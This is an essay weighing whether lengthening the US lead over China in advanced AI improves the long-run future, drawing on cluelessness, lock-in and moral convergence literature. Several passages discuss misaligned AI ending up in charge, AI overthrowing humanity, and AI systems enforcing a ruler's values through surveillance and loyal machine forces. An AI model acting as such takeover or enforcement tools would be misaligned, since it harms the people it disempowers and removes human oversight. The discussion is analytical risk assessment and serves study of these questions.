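# Can we know whether changing who controls advanced AI makes the long-run future better?

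## What would it mean to know the long-run sign of a shift in AI control?

Many people try to influence who leads in artificial intelligence. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, donors fund research and lobbying, and engineers choose employers partly by who they want to lead. Much of this effort aims to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. Some of the reasons are near-term, such as military security. But advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may also affect civilisation for centuries or much longer. Some people work to maintain an American lead because they expect it to make that long-run future better.

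An analyst in Washington might spend five years on a policy meant to lengthen the US lead over China in AI. If the policy succeeds and Chinese laboratories fall a few months further behind, she would like to know the sign of its effect, meaning whether its total expected effect over the whole future is positive or negative. The direction of an effect is usually easier to judge than its size, but when effects run for centuries, she can't assume she knows even the direction. It helps to settle first what knowing the sign would mean.

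### What the analyst actually changes

People often argue as if the choice were between American AI and Chinese AI. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 thread on the forum LessWrong, a citizen of neither country asked why artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the Chinese Communist Party should be worse than AGI under the US government. One commenter objected that hardly anyone faces that choice, and that a better but still flawed model compares a world in which China follows the US after 3–6 months with one in which it follows after 6–12 months.

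If America reaches advanced AI first either way, the analyst's policy matters only through what the extra months make possible. They might let the leader build a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), give it time to test its systems properly, or make no difference. Her policy produces a shift of control, meaning a change in the chance that a given actor leads in, or commands, the most capable AI systems, but the shift is probably small.

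Control can also move between actors other than states. An engineer who leaves one AI company for another shifts a little control between them. A law that puts the most capable systems under public command shifts control from companies to a government, and this could happen even if no one at the companies wanted it. Another commenter in the thread expects both governments to take over the leading projects as AI approaches superintelligence (AI far beyond the human level), and points out that a private firm that had built the first nuclear bomb would have had no say in its use. A treaty on joint development would shift control from one actor to a coalition. These shifts can overlap, since helping an American company may turn out to help the American government, or whoever holds office when it steps in. A "controller" is any person, group or institution whose instructions the most capable systems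 follow.

### When ignorance of the future does no harm

Every action has effects that nobody can trace. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that when they were boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument step by step. A great many actions affect which people come to exist, and the effects of what those people and their descendants do spread without limit, so an action's foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of its actual ones. Consequentialism, on Lenman's reading, holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If so, almost nobody can tell whether an important act was right, even Hitler's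 decision to start the Holocaust. But everyone can tell that this decision was wrong, so Lenman rejects consequentialism.

The difficulty arises for non-consequentialists too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves (2016) notes in *Cluelessness*. Her example is a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. That child will then live a different life from the one the other child would have lived.

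The actual effects do not average out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract the same amount of value, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of n. Ten thousand such effects typically leave a net gain or loss on the order of a hundred times the size of one effect, which is much larger than the good of one safe crossing. The chance that helping the old lady turned out for the best is therefore close to one half.

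Expected effects are easier to compare. For any story in which helping her leads, through a chain of accidents, to a tyrant in two hundred years, there is a matching story in which walking past her leads to the same tyrant, and we have no reason to think either story is more likely. If we give them equal probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the comparison depends only on what the helper can foresee. This kind of ignorance is called simple cluelessness, where the unforeseen good and bad effects are symmetrical and so can be treated as cancelling.

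The argument depends on the principle of indifference, which tells a reasoner to give mutually exclusive possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them over the others. Someone who knows only that a coin will land on one of its two sides should give heads a probability of one half. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does give different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose all one knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and everything else. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is inconsistent but defends its use in cases like the old lady's. Without some such principle, one could not criticise a person who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping her would bring about the tyrant.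 Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion, that practical rationality cannot do without the principle even though it has no independent defence.

Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that the symmetry need not be perfect. A person who helps the old lady is slightly more likely to befriend her, so the probabilities are not all equal. He considers it enough that we have no reason to expect the unforeseen consequences of either act to be systematically and substantially better.

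### When it does harm

The analyst is in a worse position. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" only when three conditions hold: there is some reason to expect that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, some reason to expect the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Friederich adopts these conditions, and one of his examples is a politician deciding whether to go to war with a neighbouring country.

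A push for an AI lead fits the description well. A longer American lead might leave the most powerful technology in a country with courts, elections and a free press, but the push might also speed up the race. Friederich discusses almost the same case, in which a developer that tries to stay at the frontier and outcompete less careful rivals could raise the danger, because AGI might then arrive before there is agreement on how to keep it from going catastrophically wrong. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the hope about courts and the fear about haste are different in kind, and neither is offset by an equally likely chance that dropping the policy would have the same effect. Giving them equal weight because both are inconclusive would be arbitrary.

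His paper also explains why the two sorts of ignorance feel so different. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it. The link from an old lady's crossing to a particular child's birth is extremely sensitive, while the link from smoking to lung cancer is much less so, because it holds across all sorts of people and places. A rival that speeds up when it sees itself falling behind looks more like the smoking case. This could happen under many circumstances, so the analyst can reason about it and can't dismiss it as noise.

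*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. This dispute matters little for control of AI, because there are specific, conflicting reasons for and against a lead however one classifies the example of the old lady.

### When a sign counts as known

The analyst could try to put a probability on each possible outcome, but for some questions her evidence will not determine a single number. The usual example, which Mogensen borrows from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. One honest response is to keep the whole range, which is called an imprecise probability. Formally, her beliefs are represented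 by a set of probability functions, one for each way of filling in the numbers that the evidence allows.

A set of functions gives no single expected value to maximise, so choosing requires a new rule. Mogensen examines the maximality rule, by which one option is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. Consider a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black. Red is the better bet if the urn holds few black balls, and black is better if it holds many, so neither is preferable. They are not equally good either. If they were, adding a dollar to the prize for red would make red preferable, but black would still be the better bet if the urn held many black balls.

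Maximality can let a person turn down two bets, one after the other, that would together have guaranteed a gain of $5. A rival rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, avoids this problem but requires everyone to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is right.

A stricter Bayesian would tell the analyst to write down her best guess. DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, considers the complaint that reluctance to commit to a number is mere discomfort. He replies that the number would be arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't favour it over many others. He grants that people have to choose something anyway, but argues that this doesn't show that the reasons favour what they choose. I would say the same of the analyst, who may well act on a best guess without knowing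 the sign.

The sign of a shift counts as known when every reasonable way of filling in the numbers gives the same sign. The weak point of this test is deciding what counts as reasonable. The forum post *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probability functions, so a small, arbitrary change in where we draw it can turn complete indeterminacy into a firm preference. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to state, with any verdict, which numbers a person would have to believe for the sign to flip, so that readers can judge how far-fetched those numbers are.

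### The numbers to fill in

For a shift between two possible controllers, A and B, a short formula holds the quantities that matter:

change in expected value = δ(sA·qA − sB·qB) − c·q

- δ (delta) is the added chance that A rather than B controls AI. If a policy raises America's chance from 60% to 62%, δ is 0.02.
- sA and sB are the chances of avoiding catastrophe under A and under B, where catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI.
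- qA and qB are the values of the future under each if catastrophe is avoided, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a very good future is 1.
- c is the extra chance of catastrophe that the push itself causes, whoever ends up in control, and q without a subscript is the average of qA and qB, weighted by each side's chance of control.

The formula is the expected value after the push minus the expected value before it. If A's chance of control is p before the push, the expected value before it is p·sA·qA + (1 − p)·sB·qB. The push raises p by δ and lowers both sA and sB by c. The average q in the formula is taken at the chances after the push.

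Since s and q multiply, a controller with better values can still be the worse choice if it is more reckless. If A offers the better future (qA = 1, qB = 0.8) but is more reckless (sA = 0.7, sB = 0.9), the products are 0.70 for A and 0.72 for B, so B is slightly better. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* similarly argues that we should ask whether a nation's laboratories seem likely to produce a superintelligence that follows its leaders' wishes before we ask what those leaders would do with one. A large gap between qA and qB over the very long run requires that the controller's choices last, so it depends heavily on lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

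The last term, c·q, can matter even if c is tiny, because δ may be tiny too and c puts the whole future at stake. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Bostrom considers conservative, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The two terms cancel at a break-even value of c, and a push with a higher c does harm even when A is the better controller.

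The formula simplifies a good deal. In the analyst's real case, America may lead with or without the push, and the extra months count toward δ only to the extent that they raise the chance that Washington ends up in control. If the leader spends those months on safety tests, the push lowers the risk of catastrophe and c is negative. A push might also change qA, for instance by putting the winning project under military command, and the comparison would then need a different qA.

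### Three ways to doubt the analyst

Someone who doubts that the analyst has improved the future may mean that the sign is unknown. Suppose that δ is 0.02 and there are no side effects (all the numbers here are invented). One colleague thinks both countries are equally careful, with s at 0.8, but values the American future at 1 and the other at 0.7. The policy is then worth +0.0048. A second colleague values both futures at 0.8 but expects American laboratories to take more risks, with sA at 0.7 and sB at 0.8. The policy is then worth −0.0016. If both colleagues are reasonable, the analyst does not know the sign, and possibilities that none of the three has thought of can only add to the uncertainty.

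Even if we know the sign, the difference may be tiny. If s is 0.8 for both countries, qA is 1 and qB is 0.99, the policy is worth +0.00016, a thirtieth of the first colleague's figure. That could still be a lot in absolute terms, because a whole future is at stake, but it makes sense to compare it with what else the analyst could have done with five years.

People easily shift between these two doubts. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests that the differences among human political systems are almost nothing next to a superintelligence, and then that accidents of culture and individual psychology might matter more than the system. If the first suggestion is right, the gap between the countries is small, whereas the second allows a large gap that nobody can predict from the form of government.

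The remaining doubt is that the difference between controllers is real but side effects outweigh it. The policy was worth +0.0048 for the first colleague. If the push also adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and the chances of control after it are even, then q is 0.85, the side effect subtracts 0.0085, and the total is −0.0037. America is still the better controller on these numbers, but the push is a bad way to favour it, and a gentler method might have a positive total.

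The same side effect lowers the second colleague's total by 0.008, to −0.0096, so both colleagues' totals are now negative. If theirs were the only reasonable ways to fill in the numbers, the analyst would know the sign of her policy's effect without knowing which country would make the better controller.

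## How could the first holder of advanced AI shape the far future?

The gap between qA and qB in the analyst's formula represents a lasting difference, but political differences rarely last. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and wars and inventions disrupt the order those rulers left behind. Sceptics infer that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods, usually making an exception only for human extinction.

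In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill disputes both the rule and the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and if the replacements were as good as us, it would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. Similarly, AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Calling that outcome worse is already a comparison between two controllers, and so is scoring the loss of human control at 0, as the analyst's formula does. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that comparison but rule out one between American and Chinese hegemony.

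He answers the wash-out rule by arguing that past upheaval had causes, and that advanced AI could remove many of them. History could then settle into one lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in one slot.

### Storing, enforcing and defending a goal

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most careful argument that such an end to upheaval is possible. They count a feature of the world as locked in once the likely answers to a previously open question about its long-run state have narrowed to a much smaller set. Society can still change within that set. They claim that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue almost any goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

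The first holder's goals must last if they are to shape the far future. A written constitution doesn't cover many cases its drafters did not foresee, so later judges have to guess what the drafters would have wanted. With advanced AI, the first holder could store a whole mind that holds their values, and their successors could consult it on each new case. Digital error correction makes copying mistakes extremely unlikely, even over billions of years. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

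Someone then has to carry out the goals. Human officials have desires of their own, but AI systems could do every job the institution needs. This step assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but the authors suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution. If it is never solved and people keep building stronger systems anyway, the authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so ordinary human politics would not continue in that case either.

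Even a well-aligned system's values might change as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for important decisions, brief several copies differently and have them debate, or take a majority vote among systems with different histories. As a last resort, it could forbid any reasoning that might change the system's values, but that could mean giving up philosophy.

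The last step is defence, assuming the institution already dominates the world. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, which a society with energy sources other than sunlight could survive. The remaining threats are hostile aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

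In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised a problem that exact copying does not solve. In a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, an AI might find a convincing but mistaken argument that a new design would yield twice as much. If all the civilisation's AIs shared the flaw that made the argument convincing, they would rebuild everything around something that isn't pleasure. A majority vote would not help, because every voter would have the same flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed that a civilisation which keeps thinking about its values can't be sure where its thinking will lead. The post's argument is therefore strongest for rigid institutions that no longer reconsider their values.

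Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, is more sceptical. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change what they pursue. Software still rots even though it can be copied forever. I think the specific remedies for drift partly answer this objection, but they don't address Hanson's other objection, that immortality does not help anyone take over the world. Bacteria, which until recently were thought to be immortal, still compete all the time. Hanson thinks only an extremely fast jump in AI ability might produce a takeover, and he doubts that it will happen.

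### How rulers might use it

MacAskill focuses more on how likely lock-in is, and describes several ways it could happen. The most direct is an AI-enforced constitution. A dominant government trains an AI to understand and enforce it, puts that AI in charge of police and military robots, and occasionally reloads the original AI to check that its successors still follow the constitution. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do, so lock-in of this kind does not require a single world power.

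Rulers might also avoid death by copying their minds. If Stalin had been able to do this in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could design their subjects too. Most future beings will probably be AIs whose preferences someone chooses, and a regime whose citizens want to obey doesn't need secret police. Even without a dictator, each generation could build its own moral norms into the next. People may also learn to edit their own minds, which would let a religious zealot make his faith immune to evidence. If he held power for thousands of years, everyone else would have to live with that choice.

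Concentrated power adds to the danger because it removes the rivals who used to force change. A world dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument, and MacAskill thinks someone who becomes one is more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Space settlement could make the division of power permanent even without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them, whether they are allocated first come, first served or by an auction that favours the richest. The race could start early, since sending small probes to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

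A ruler doesn't need any of these tools to exist on the day they take power. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the decisive moment could come well before anyone can fix values permanently.

### What the one-third estimate means

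MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be either worthless (0) or excellent (1), with even odds today. The variance is then 0.25, and a fall of one third would leave about 0.167 on average. A person who saw how this century turned out would still be quite uncertain, having moved, for example, from 50% to about 79% or 21% confidence in the excellent future.

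The number is his own judgement, which he supports with qualitative reasons. He starts from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and thinks it more likely than not that explosive growth would follow. He then expects power to concentrate and those who hold it to try to keep it, as they did, for example, in the crusade against the Cathars and Stalin's purges. Each step is plausible, but someone who gave each a somewhat lower probability could easily end up well below a third. The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of who leads in AI, because it covers everything that might become fixed this century, including decisions about space and the design of minds that could turn out differently under the same government.

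### From a lead to dominance

The leader would probably need a decisive strategic advantage to impose any of this on the whole world. The usual route to one is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI does a large share of research, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

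The most important factor is whether each doubling of capability comes faster than the last. Suppose capability doubles every six months and a rival is six months behind. The leader always has twice the rival's capability. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Just over eleven months in, the leader has doubled four times and reached sixteen times its starting level. The rival, still six months behind, has not finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than eight times as capable. Real growth would eventually hit physical limits, but the leader might only need to be far ahead for a while.

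Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country will get that far. Chinese laboratories follow American ones within months and at a fraction of the cost, and he thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely. He compares AI to the atomic bomb. Many of the bomb's developers expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years. The comparison shows that a rival can catch up on a revolutionary weapon, but AI is supposed to help design its successors, which the bomb did not do. The explosion argument is weaker in assuming that the rival gets no help from the leader. A rival that can steal the leader's models or learn from their outputs speeds up whenever the leader does.

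Nuclear weapons are also an obstacle to a decisive advantage. China can deter an American attack without matching American AI, as long as enough of its warheads would survive a first strike and reach American cities. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would need a way to find and disable those warheads or stop them in flight. Advanced AI might eventually provide one, but a lead on software tests is very far from that. If deterrence held until technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent, it might freeze the balance of power, and each side could then lock in its own values at home.

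Building factories also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much slower gains wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments, and a better drone design still has to be manufactured. The leader in software may therefore not be the leader overall. Fortune (2026) reports that China installs more industrial robots than the United States, and an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* considers whether the United States could offset a Chinese industrial lead on Earth by getting ahead in space.

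### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend heavily on the measure. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

In 2026 the test scores of American and Chinese models moved much closer together. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a 3% gap on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. But only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. When two models already answer most of the questions correctly, a small difference in scores can also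 hide a large difference in ability.

By late November the gap looked wide again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47. It cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two slightly older models and suggests the lag could reach nine. Part of the change comes from a new scoring method, but the article also attributes it to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and better defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is right, policies like the analyst's can change the gap by months.

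Rankings can change quickly too. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. China's gap with the US is also much larger for some skills, including cyberattacks, which matter more than most skills to anyone worried about a decisive advantage. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

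Recent estimates of the lead in months range from about four to nine, and they cover only models that outsiders can test. A lead of that size would probably matter little if progress stayed steady, but it could be decisive if each doubling came much faster than the last. We can't tell from these measurements which will happen.

### When the controller's identity lasts

If the leader gains control and avoids catastrophe, its identity has a lasting effect only if lock-in occurs while it, or a successor it chose, still holds control. If a coup, an election or a revolution hands the systems to someone else first, the later holder's values may last instead. The original leader also makes little difference to the far future if lock-in never happens, or if everyone would have settled on the same values anyway.

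This can make the analyst's estimates much smaller. Her more optimistic colleague valued the policy at +0.0048, assuming that the American future was better by 0.3. Suppose instead that lock-in has a 25% chance of happening in time whichever country wins, and that the American future is better by 0.3 if it does and equally good if it doesn't. The policy is then worth +0.0012.

The chance of lock-in may differ between controllers. Suppose A and B would both lock in a future worth 0.7, while a future that stays open is worth 0.9. If the chance of lock-in is 20% under A and 60% under B, then qA is 0.86 and qB is 0.78. A is the better controller here, even though the two want equally good things, because A is more likely to leave the future open.

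## Would the far future be much the same whoever builds advanced AI?

Lock-in would matter little to the analyst if America and China would lock in the same thing, and many people expect something close to this. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people think that even a world under a single ruler would have quite a good chance of ending up nearly as good as it could be. Some of them think so without believing in objective moral truth.

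Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post on artificial superintelligence, makes a modest version of the argument, assuming that AI will obey at least one human. The post argues that a leader with near-absolute power would not have to fear rebellion, so he would gain little by hurting people. With superhuman advice on how to help them, he would need only a little altruism for things to turn out well. The blogger sees a psychopath in charge as the main danger, thinks leaders vary far more within each country than between the US and China, and has only a minor preference for an American lead.

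But a ruler could give everyone health, comfort and safety and still waste most of what the future might have held. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether we can hope for a near-best future through moral convergence, meaning that different people or societies arrive at the same moral views after enough reflection. The convergence would have to be widespread among those with power, accurate about what makes the future good, and strong enough to motivate them. They would also have to remain motivated to do what's best even if it turned out to be something they didn't expect. For example, someone who fights poverty because she thinks that's best has the right motivation only if she would switch on learning that something else was better.

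Their requirements are this strict because they think near-best futures are a narrow target, a claim they defend in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The analyst can also drop one of the requirements, because if both countries would settle on the same mistaken values, the future would be worse but it still wouldn't matter who won.

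### Would reflection bring rulers together?

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might be one of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. People who think a good life consists of getting what one wants would see little value in it.

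Some agreement is also just the result of pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it, and in 1890 the Church's president received a revelation that it should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Walkers who keep changing direction at random also drift apart, though more slowly. They are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 one-metre steps each, and about 141 metres apart after 10,000. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree today only because they haven't reflected enough for their views to diverge.

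The comparison with walkers assumes, however, that the arguments don't favour any view. If the arguments for one view are better, even a weak pull towards it could keep people's views close together however long they reflect. The forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives an optimistic example. It expects a Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure to agree after ideal reflection, on the grounds that Catholicism is false and that a mind has to avoid some simple true thoughts to go on believing it. Such reflection would settle disputes that depend on facts, as Moorhouse and MacAskill accept many moral disputes do, but it would not bring agreement between two people who accept all the same facts and still want different things.

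Much of the world has moved towards liberal values over the last few centuries, and Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations that don't assume societies tend towards the same values whoever holds power. Liberalism's spread may have been a single event that could easily have gone another way, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberalism may suit industrial economies, which depend on human labour as an economy run by AI would not. Much past progress also came from mistreated groups that organised and protested. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do that, and neither can digital minds whose makers have trained them never to complain.

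AI advisers could greatly help a ruler with moral reflection. Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and a superintelligence might do much better. It could run billions of simulations in which the ruler reflects for millions of years from different starting points. But the ruler would have to want this help. Politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, and a ruler could use AI the same way. Even an honest adviser might be unable to make the ruler understand its conclusions, much as we would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest of 2500 BC. People also reject conclusions they suspect are right. Someone may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after long enough reflection, he couldn't justify putting his partner's interests above a stranger's.

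### With and without a moral truth

Whether different builders of advanced AI would be drawn toward the same future depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Moral realists believe there are. If they're right, superintelligent reasoners would have something to converge on, but the truth might strike most people as alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. On that view, people may choose not to learn the truth, as some avoid a lecture about how much they should give to charity. Others hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case whole societies could learn the truth and ignore it.

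If there are no objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is even less likely. The most promising anti-realist view says that what's right for you is whatever an idealised version of you would want. But each person has to choose how to idealise themselves, and no method is more correct than another. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Shared human nature won't lead them to the same answer, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large.

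The realist half of this case seems weaker to me because it rests on guesses about how stubborn people would be after more reflection than anyone has ever done.

A popular middle position is that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than either extreme. If human nature is too vague to pick out a narrow target, something in the world itself would have to lead people to it, and would probably lead some aliens and AIs there too. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention variants in which only people of the same nation or religion converge. The analyst would need such a variant to think that Americans would reach the best future but Chinese people would not. If nobody converges, most American leaders would miss her ideal too, and if nearly everybody does, Chinese leaders would also reach it.

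She could still favour one country for other reasons. It might be more likely to let people reflect freely, for example, or less likely to end up with a cruel ruler.

### Would great wealth make rulers generous?

People's selfish wants tend to run out sooner than their altruistic ones. Suppose a person gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on himself and a millionth of a unit from each dollar he spends on others. The next dollar on himself is worth 1/x units, so he spends his first million on himself and everything after that on others. With two million dollars he gives away half, and with a billion he gives away 99.9%. Whoever controls advanced AI could be far richer than that, so they might use nearly all of their resources to do good even if they had only a faint wish to.

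Today's billionaires don't behave like this. Together they own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence, which seems right, since some billionaires may plan to give later.

The more serious problem is that selfish wants may never be satisfied. A ruler might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want to own as many galaxies as possible, or want bigger monuments than his rival's. Even if his selfish wants were satisfied, he might spend the remaining resources on a mistaken ideology.

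A slower process could favour altruists. People who care about the distant future save more, so over time they might come to own most of the world's wealth. But patient people can also be selfish or misguided. And if someone makes the big decisions early, the savers won't have had time to build up that wealth.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree about what is good can still make deals. Suppose most people want a comfortable, recognisably human utopia, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. AI might make such deals easy to find and impossible to break. Moorhouse and MacAskill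 consider this kind of moral trade the most likely route to a near-best future.

Compromise works much less well when both sides always want more of the same thing. If Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, every temple built for one god uses resources that could have gone to the other. Great wealth could make such conflicts common, because everyone's more modest wants would be satisfied first. People with the right values might then be a small minority even among those who want ever more resources. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of those who want ever more.

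Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he agrees, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Suppose people use 2% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does thirty times as much harm as a unit used otherwise does good. The harm then cancels more than 60% of the good that the other 98% achieves. These numbers are invented, but a few executed threats could ruin a rich and otherwise happy civilisation if bad things take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or matter more.

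A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether threats would fade if there is a moral truth, since more intelligent agents should be better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. Better judgment might reduce threats from fanatics, but someone with correct moral views could still make threats if they didn't care about morality.

Trade also requires several parties with something to offer. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right values. Majority rule can also block trade, because a majority may ban things that only a minority values. So if trade is our best hope, it matters who controls advanced AI, because only some controllers would share power, tolerate minorities and stop threats.

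### A future worth 5–10% of its potential

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis. This is a personal best guess, and it leaves out futures containing suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls a big caveat.

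It also doesn't measure the gap between A and B. An average of 7.5% could mean that every controller would achieve 7.5%, or that A would achieve 15% and B nothing.

People have also questioned the scale. It implies that we should turn down many truly wonderful futures, even if they were guaranteed, for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the scale. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible need not be hollow. Our own world without its harm and pain might be such a future, but the joy in it would be real. He also grants that some views make a great future easier to reach. If you only need your own corner of the universe to be how you like it, and the rest to contain nothing repugnant, many different controllers might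 satisfy you.

Someone who measures the future this way has much more reason to accept Bayesian Investor's claim that most leaders would do well enough.

Another participant in the thread objects that aiming at a narrow target will probably fail, so we should instead strengthen society's ability to keep improving. On this view, how free a controller would leave later generations to correct its mistakes matters more than whether its present leaders have the right ideals.

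### If competition decides

Perhaps neither controller would get to choose the far future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone deciding that humanity should farm.

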